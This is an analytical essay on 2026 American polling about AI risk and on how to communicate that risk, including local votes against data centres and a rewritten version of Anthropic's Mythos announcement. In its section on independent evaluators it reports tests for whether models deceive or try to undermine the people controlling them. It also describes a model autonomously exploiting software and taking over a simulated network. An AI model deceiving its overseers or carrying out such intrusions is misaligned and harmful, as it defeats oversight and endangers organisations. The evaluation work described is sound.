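Pollsters could ask a better question by describing one event, such as criminals using AI to shut down a local hospital's computers, and asking how likely people think it is in the next year. They could then ask the same people about a shutdown without AI. The difference between the answers would show whether AI adds to people's existing worry about hackers.

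### What changed and what did not

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for the Economist on 18–21 September, gives the impression that the public had suddenly become alarmed. But responses to Quinnipiac's question about daily life changed little between a poll published on 30 March and one in September, when 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the reverse. The Mythos announcement and Coxon's resignation both came between those two Quinnipiac polls.

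Both findings can be correct, because a warning about extinction is not evidence of whether a chatbot will be useful at work next week. Someone could read Coxon's posts, become much more worried about the next decade and still give the same answer about daily life.

Views on the speed of AI also seem to have changed little. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before September:

- 59% in January, in a Fox News poll cited by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026)
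- 63% in February, among 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026)
- 71% in May, according to YouGov (2026)
- 64% in late September, according to AP-NORC

The pollsters offered different answers, and only repeated questions with the same wording can reliably show a change, so these results should not be read as a rise in spring followed by a fall in autumn. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% of respondents said they were not sure. Without them, the share saying "too quickly" would be 63 / 84 = 75%, the highest of the four.

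When Reuters/Ipsos repeated a question, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March. This led to the headline about a "new high". But if the August poll was about as large as September's, the three-point rise could be due to chance, since a difference would need to be nearly four points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

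Polling suggests that Americans are growing more worried about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%.

The largest change is a new gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share is now 61% among liberals and almost unchanged at 44% among conservatives. The September poll for the Economist found a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

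Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would predict this kind of split once regulation became the proposed remedy and a Republican president opposed it. Differences in trust would predict it too, and the polls don't show which explanation is right. The split is far from complete. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

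### Why stated concern is greater than salience

A poll about AI brings the subject to mind for people who may not have thought about it for a month. When asked about any serious danger, from asteroids to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, many people will say they are at least somewhat concerned, because that is the sensible answer.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questioner says, especially if they have no firm opinion. Survey researchers call this acquiescence or agreement bias. It is strongest when people can only agree or disagree, and weaker for questions like AP-NORC's, which offered "too slow" as an answer. Many people lack firm views about AI. In March, 53% of Americans said they knew just some or hardly anything about it (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

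Most importantly, people can say in the same interview that they are very concerned about AI, rent, crime and the climate, without having to choose between them. Some of the autumn questions included a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. But people who think AI is already moving too fast give up very little by agreeing to slow it down. A harder test would be whether they would accept higher taxes to fund safety inspectors, or vote against a candidate they otherwise liked.

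Gallup comes closer to measuring salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It gives people no list of answers to choose from. In the first nine months of 2026, between 25% and 38% named an economic problem (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026).

In other polls before the November elections, voters compared issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. In October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been the most important issue for four years and had never ranked higher. An AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

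SmarterArticles supports the same point with weaker evidence, noting that AI was not among the 16 topics in Gallup's March survey of Americans' worries. But Gallup chose the topics, so respondents could not have named AI. The omission shows what Gallup thought worth asking about before the Mythos announcement and the alarm of September.

Questions about the most important problem can understate how much people care about AI. A voter who ranks AI fifth counts towards Quinnipiac's 73% but does not move AI up Gallup's list, yet that voter may still care enough to sign a petition or support a new law. Questions about concern therefore give an upper estimate of how much people care and questions about the most important problem give a lower one. For AI, the two estimates are very far apart.

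### Why worried people keep using chatbots

Americans have grown more worried about AI while using it more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it personally fell from 51% to 38%.

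SmarterArticles argues that people who truly believed AI might destroy humanity would act on that belief, and it takes the absence of boycotts and mass protests as a sign that the belief is shallow. It cites a February 2026 march in London that drew about 300 people and that its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

That is a very small number, but the march took place more than six months before the September warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them. Using a chatbot is also poor evidence of indifference. One person who gives up ChatGPT loses something useful without measurably reducing the danger, just as one driver who sells a car doesn't measurably slow climate change. A worried person can reasonably keep using AI and still want the government to regulate it.

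Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to create assignments but worries about its effects on children and is frustrated that the president opposes regulation. They also interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who is afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told them. Both are concerned, but a poll about concern would not reveal that Theusch sees no action that would help.

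### How public and expert rankings differ

Public and expert worries are hard to compare because researchers seldom ask both groups the same question. The best-known survey to do so, by Pew, questioned the public and about 1,000 AI experts in the second half of 2024, before most of the advances that caused the recent alarm. It found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The survey also found that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but around two thirds of each group were highly concerned about false information.

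For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about a range of bad outcomes. The most common concern was the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Leaders and experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2026 report ranked cyber insecurity far above AI itself among dangers for the next two years. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% of Americans were most concerned about higher electricity costs from AI, 24% about blackouts and 21% about lost jobs. More than half therefore chose a problem with electricity. The list of answers may partly explain this, but higher bills and blackouts are also the effects of AI that a household would notice first.

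### The votes against data centres

Electricity bills became an election issue because of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

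AI mattered much less in contests between candidates. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside the ballot measures and some local races. Members of both parties had still campaigned on AI, raising job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while those favouring safety did well, though a group can do well by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

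People may have largely voted against data centres and ignored software flaws because they act on dangers they can see. A data centre is a huge building at a known address, and the neighbours may be able to hear it. An unpatched flaw in a bank's software has none of these features.

Worry about local problems explains the same votes at least as well. Opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The town has to live with these problems, while most of the benefits go to AI companies and their customers elsewhere. Residents often object to landfills and motorways for similar reasons, so someone could vote against a data centre without having an opinion about AI.

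Organised opponents also played a part, since measures rarely reach the ballot unless somebody campaigns for them. The 41 places are therefore not a representative sample of American towns, and opposition there may have been unusually strong to begin with. But in a separate poll cited by EconoTimes, 72% of respondents also opposed an AI data centre in their community.

The form of the vote also mattered, because a ballot measure, like a poll question, puts a single named issue to voters. They do not have to think of AI unprompted or rank it above inflation. In a race for Congress, they choose one candidate for every issue at once, so AI can decide their vote only if it outweighs the other issues or the candidates are otherwise equal.

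The parties also gave voters little reason to choose between them on AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even intense worry about AI would not have led these people, roughly 60% of the public, to favour one party's candidate. In the same survey, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but this may largely reflect general discontent, since 73% thought the country was heading in the wrong direction.

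Having a direct choice about data centres explains how opposition to them turned into action, but not why people opposed them. Judging by what opponents said, the main reason was probably local cost, though the visibility of data centres may have helped them organise. Future votes could test this. If towns approve data centres whose owners guarantee that household bills will not rise, cost was the main objection. If they still refuse, but accept warehouses of the same size that use as much water and power, the objection is to AI.

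## Which ways of communicating the risk work

A warning works when it leaves people believing roughly what the evidence supports and helps them do something useful. In April, a good warning would have calmed someone who thought hackers were about to empty every bank account, and made a hospital manager who dismissed the whole story as advertising more worried. *Five rules for evidence communication*, a comment first published in Nature, likewise urges scientists to inform people rather than persuade them, and to avoid unwarranted certainty and neat narratives.

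Most experiments measure only whether a message changed people's minds. A false message can do that too, so a large change in belief does not by itself show that the message worked.

### Independent messengers

Speakers are more believable when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal persuaded people when arguing for tougher courts but not when arguing for more lenient ones. A company may not gain this credibility by warning about its own product. Sceptics thought the Mythos warning was good for Anthropic's business.

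The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had no model to sell, and sceptics seem to have treated its report with more respect than Anthropic's announcement, though nobody has measured this. The report's content also earned some of that respect. AISI put OpenAI's models through the same tests as Mythos, whereas Anthropic had compared Mythos only with its own earlier models in the Firefox test. The report also explained how its tests could overstate or understate Mythos's abilities. The simulations had no defenders, so Mythos might be weaker in real life, but its failure on simulated industrial equipment did not prove it was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the simulation. The report ended with advice that any organisation could follow, such as installing security updates regularly, controlling who has access to systems and keeping logs.

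AISI could test Mythos only because Anthropic gave it access, and a short test from outside cannot show how a company trains and uses its models. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised them "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can examine the material and publish their conclusions.

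In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, on terms set out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the people controlling them. The table compares Apollo's terms, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with METR's at Anthropic.

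| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Publication | METR may publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redactions | Anthropic may require them in set categories, and decides what falls into each category | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
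| What readers can learn about the gaps | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which questions Apollo could not assess |

The last row matters most to a reader deciding how far to trust the result. METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published in November and covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they can see from the table how much. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)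 calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the arrangement.

Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused. These rules are a serious weakness, because employees who report problems may not want OpenAI to know who they are. OpenAI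 replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote a month before the agreement took effect, but its terms do not remove either objection.

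METR's lack of authority is a strong objection to treating it as a regulator. It matters less if METR is only a messenger, which needs to see the evidence and be free to report it. Social ties could bias METR in either role. Friends of Anthropic's staff might go easy on the company, but people in the same social circles may also share its fears about AI. Readers who suspect leniency should discount METR's reassurances, and those who suspect shared fears should discount its warnings.

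Funding is less of a concern. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. Because AISI is among METR's funders, a danger confirmed by both is slightly less well supported than it would be by two independent opinions.

### Probabilities instead of bare alarms

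A warning that something bad may happen is more useful if it includes a probability, because people with more to lose should act at lower probabilities. Suppose a busy town would lose more from icy roads than a quieter one, so salting is worthwhile there when the chance of ice is above 17%, but in the quieter town only when it is above 50%. A forecast of "possible frost" does little to help either town decide. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of ice, the busy town can see that it should salt its roads, and the quieter town can see that salting isn't worth the money.

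Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested such forecasts in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), before their road-salting experiment on false alarms. People who saw the probability of freezing as well as the predicted temperature made better decisions than people who saw only the temperature, and they lost less trust in the forecast when it was wrong. This makes sense, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost has already said that frost is unlikely. Probabilities may therefore protect against warning fatigue as well as help people decide.

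Numbers communicate risk more precisely than words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's prediction that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread was similarly imprecise. A bank planning its budget needs to know whether to expect this in three months or three years.

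Stating a risk as a probability works only if forecasters know how reliable their probabilities are. Meteorologists make thousands of forecasts, so they can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction this way, and printing it as a percentage may make it look more scientific than it is. Probabilities suit smaller predictions with a deadline, such as whether a rival will release an equally capable model within a year. If a company makes many such predictions, outsiders can eventually check whether the events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

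### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Telling people how uncertain a figure is lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly in a set of experiments, although communicators often fear that admitting doubt will lose them the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw a figure alone and others saw it with a statement of how uncertain it was. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but most of the loss of trust came from vague verbal statements, and numerical ranges did little harm.

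This suggests a simple improvement to the April announcement, which could have given a range instead of "thousands of serious vulnerabilities" and noted that experts had checked 198 of them. But the experiments mostly used figures such as unemployment and immigration, and readers may be less forgiving of an uncertain figure from a company with something to sell.

Another disadvantage of hedged messages is that fewer people may see them. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) combined an analysis of real online posts with a controlled experiment and found that expressing uncertainty about scientific findings made them spread less. Careful warnings may therefore keep readers' trust but reach fewer people than careless ones.

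Caveats also disappear when other people shorten a message. OpenAI's cautious statement about GPT-2 became "too dangerous to release". Organisations can guard against this by writing the short versions themselves. METR (2025) tries to give the most accurate description possible at every length, from one sentence to a full report. It had just found that software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools, and it worried that people would conclude that AI was useless in general. A similar one-sentence summary of AISI's test would be that Mythos took over a small, undefended company network in three of ten attempts. A journalist who copied only that sentence would still report the main limitation.

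### Fear joined to a feasible action

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is the best-known account of when fear makes warnings more effective. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can act try to control the danger, while those who think they cannot try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is propaganda.

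On this theory, a frightening story about Mythos that offers no advice could cause some of the disbelief that critics blame on Anthropic's motives. Readers who can do nothing about a collapse of the banking system may feel better if they decide the story was just marketing. But many people who called it marketing had good reasons, so the theory is not a reason to dismiss sceptics as frightened.

A small 1965 experiment suggests that people need both some fear and a plan to act on a warning. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. Some of the booklets also included a campus map with the health centre marked, and asked students to work out when they could go. About 28% of the students with the map got vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those without it. The more frightening booklets changed attitudes but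 made no difference to the number vaccinated. A further group got the instructions without any frightening material, and none of them went. Only nine students were vaccinated in all, so the exact percentages mean little.

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have tested the idea since:

- Witte and Mike Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when people also believed they could act effectively. Strong fear with little sense of being able to act produced the most defensive reactions.
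- Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Threatening communication*, kept only studies that had varied both the threat and people's ability to act, and had measured behaviour. Few studies qualified. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act.
- Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals worked on average, and worked better with a statement that the recommended action was effective and feasible. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

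Peters and colleagues and Tannenbaum and colleagues disagree about whether fear has no effect without a feasible action or only a weaker one. Peters and colleagues used stricter rules for including studies and had far less data. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted changes in attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, and people often fail to act on their intentions. Both results support combining a frightening message with an action people can take.

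In the largest analysis, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had seen a fear appeal would have about a 58% chance of scoring higher on the outcome than one who had not, compared with 50% if the appeals had no effect. An effect of this size is useful in a campaign that reaches millions of people, but most individuals would behave much as before.

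Nearly all this research concerns health, where a person can get vaccinated or stop smoking and benefit directly. With AI, some people can do much more than others. Warnings about hacking have an advantage over warnings about superintelligence because a hospital's IT manager can arrange for faster patching and a household can switch on automatic updates. But the truck driver in Minnesota who told reporters that he could do nothing about self-driving trucks was largely right, and so is anyone who concludes the same after hearing only that AI may cause extinction. People can vote or write to a politician, but one person's letter changes the danger so little that it may not satisfy the second of Witte's judgements.

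### Concrete stories and their risks

Stories can help people imagine harms that would not otherwise occur to them. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked people what could go wrong with health tools such as stress monitors. Among people who had not read stories about the tools, 79.1% of the answers concerned privacy or well-being. People who had read short stories about someone using the tools spread their answers more evenly across 17 types of harm. This may be the main benefit of a story when the risk is a software flaw, which gives people almost nothing to picture.

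Stories seem less effective at getting people to act. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested AI-written letters about climate change in the voice of a person living in the future. The letters heightened readers' emotions but did not make them do more about the climate, and a letter from the reader's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues found that appeals describing one named victim raised no more money than appeals giving a statistic. They were repeating, with a larger sample, a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, on which charities had long based their belief that a named victim raises more.

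Stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes an event easier to imagine but less likely. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's estimates should have included floods caused by a California earthquake.

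Suppose a story about an AI-assisted attack on a hospital has five steps, from the discovery of a flaw to the death of a patient, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before. A reader may find every step believable and so find the whole story believable. But the chance that all five happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Readers could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the danger is only 17%, when an attack could also succeed in ways the story leaves out. Real cases avoid much of this problem because they have already happened. A writer can use the Colonial Pipeline shutdown to show what a break-in can do to ordinary people, then add that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws.

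### Experiments on warnings about AI

Few randomised experiments have tested warnings about AI, and the best-known result comes from a non-randomised survey of an audience before and after a public event. At the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and then answered questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

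The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could not move by a small amount. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

About 180 people attended, so half the audience is missing from the comparison. All of them had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and no control group heard a different talk. The speaker was also one of the two researchers, and although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given higher answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for.

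Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The talk may have given newcomers arguments that experts had already considered, or newcomers may have been easier to sway. Kestin had put several counterarguments to Soares on stage, and experts may have been better able to judge them. Nobody knows the true probability, so the study cannot show whether the audience left better informed. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%.

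A randomised experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoids some of these problems. The researchers gave Americans several pages to read about AI and surveyed their views before and after. One group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", and their views changed substantially. The other groups read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as thinking and deciding, or in mechanical ones, and this choice of words made little or no difference. Writing about a model as if it were a person may therefore help or harm a company less than critics suppose. But the second survey came straight after the reading, and repeated exposure over months might have an effect that one sitting does not.

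Specialists seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 people with training or experience in AI to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings raised concern slightly, but the result was inconclusive. With about 28 people in each of the four groups, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, more than twice the average effect of a fear appeal. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety, and suggests explaining those ideas first. That may help, but the correlation does not show that reading about AI safety causes worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

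Two other experiments, both on persuasion by AI models, bear indirectly on whether a speaker should admit to having an interest. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that tried to change their minds. The conversations were much less effective when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and reasoned counterarguments. Halving the length of its answers made no clear difference, nor did telling people that it would try to persuade them. Belief still fell by 9.1 points among people who were told this, although the results could not rule out that telling them had reduced the effect by about six points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning about AI did help people resist a model trying to change their views.

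The two results are compatible because the topics and the wording of the warnings differed. They suggest that people with good evidence lose little by admitting their purpose, while a warning may still help people who face weaker arguments. Neither experiment tested a company warning about its own product.

In another of the few randomised tests in this field, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not displace concern about present harms. None of these studies compared the same warning from a company and from an independent evaluator, or measured whether people went on to protect their computers.

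### Whether admitting danger builds trust

Nathan Gardels, editor of the magazine Noema, argued there in September 2026 that admitting danger raises anxiety without building trust. The polls from that month are consistent with this view, since most Americans were worried about AI and distrusted the leaders of AI companies. But polls taken after a warning cannot show what people would have thought without it, and they might have trusted those leaders even less if the companies had stayed silent and the danger had leaked.

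Specialists in crisis communication usually give the opposite advice. The manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tells officials to speak early, be honest about what they do not know and give people something meaningful to do. According to the manual, useful tasks ease people's anxiety and restore some sense of control. Much of this advice is based on officials' experience of past emergencies and has less experimental support than the advice about fear appeals.

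For *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. In a smaller study, University of Michigan researchers showed 1,843 people social media posts by fictional scientists. People thought better of scientists who shared their failures, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports.

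Neither study included a speaker who sells the product being warned about. A health authority that admits a vaccine has side effects acts against its own interest, whereas many people think an AI company gains from frightening them. Gardels may well be right about companies that announce a danger without giving the public a way to check it or anything to do about it. The remedy would then be to provide both, since concealing the danger would leave banks and hospitals unprepared. Companies that do so might be wrong to expect trust in return, but a reader who believes AISI's test results has enough information to install a patch, even if they still distrust Anthropic.

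### The April warning, rewritten

The following illustrative version of the April announcement assumes that Anthropic waited for AISI to finish its first tests so that both could publish on the same day.

> Our new model, Claude Mythos Preview, can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, with little human help. We think it has already found thousands of serious flaws, though that figure is our own extrapolation. Experts we hired have checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending that network, so we do not know how the model would do against a good security team. We do not know of any attack that has used the model, but we put the chance that criminals will have an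 equally capable one within 18 months at about 70%. We suggest that organisations list the systems they cannot update quickly and plan for more urgent patches than usual over the next six months. For home users, switching on automatic updates is enough. This announcement may help our business, since we sell AI and plan to sell models like this one later. We are also short of computing capacity, so we give up less by holding this one back than it may appear. By 7 October, experts chosen by an outside body will check 400 of our findings, picked at random, and publish the results without needing our approval. If those results imply fewer than 2,000 serious flaws, our claim was wrong, and we will say so here.

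The 70% is invented, because only Anthropic could supply its real estimate. The test in the last paragraph concerns flaws rather than attacks. Patching wouldn't change whether the flaws had been real, so the test avoids the preparedness paradox.

Checking a random sample of 400 findings would be enough. The margin of error for a sample of n findings is roughly 1/√n, so 400 would give the share of serious flaws to within about five percentage points. If Mythos had reported 5,000 flaws and half of the sample proved serious, the estimate would be 2,500 serious flaws, give or take 250, and the claim would pass.

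Some parts of the rewritten warning have better support than others:

| Part of the warning | Support |
|---|---|
| A probability and a date for the spread of the ability | Experiments with weather forecasts, where forecasters have a long record |
| Evidence and its limits | Experiments on conspiracy beliefs and on uncertain figures, but not on company warnings |
| A named independent evaluator | Old experiments on speakers' motives; otherwise judgement |
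| The company's interest | Mixed and indirect experiments |
| Different actions for organisations and households | Meta-analyses of fear appeals, mostly about health |
| A date on which the claim could fail | Judgement |

A statement of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure therefore cannot replace the outside check described in the last paragraph.

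The rewritten warning is also duller than the original and might have attracted less coverage. Anthropic could have reached banks and software makers directly, as it did with senior officials, but small hospitals and town councils learn of such warnings mostly from the news.

An experiment could test whether the exchange is worthwhile. Researchers could randomly give the managers of small organisations either the original announcement or the rewritten one, ask them a week later what Mythos had and had not done, and check after a month whether they had installed their overdue updates. If 20% of the first group had done so, and the researchers wanted a good chance of detecting a rise to 25% in the second, each group would need about

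16 × 0.225 × 0.775 / 0.05² ≈ 1,100 people

where 0.225 is the average of the two rates, 0.775 is the remainder and 16 is a standard multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is only slightly larger than many opinion polls, and it would measure what people know and do as well as how worried they are.
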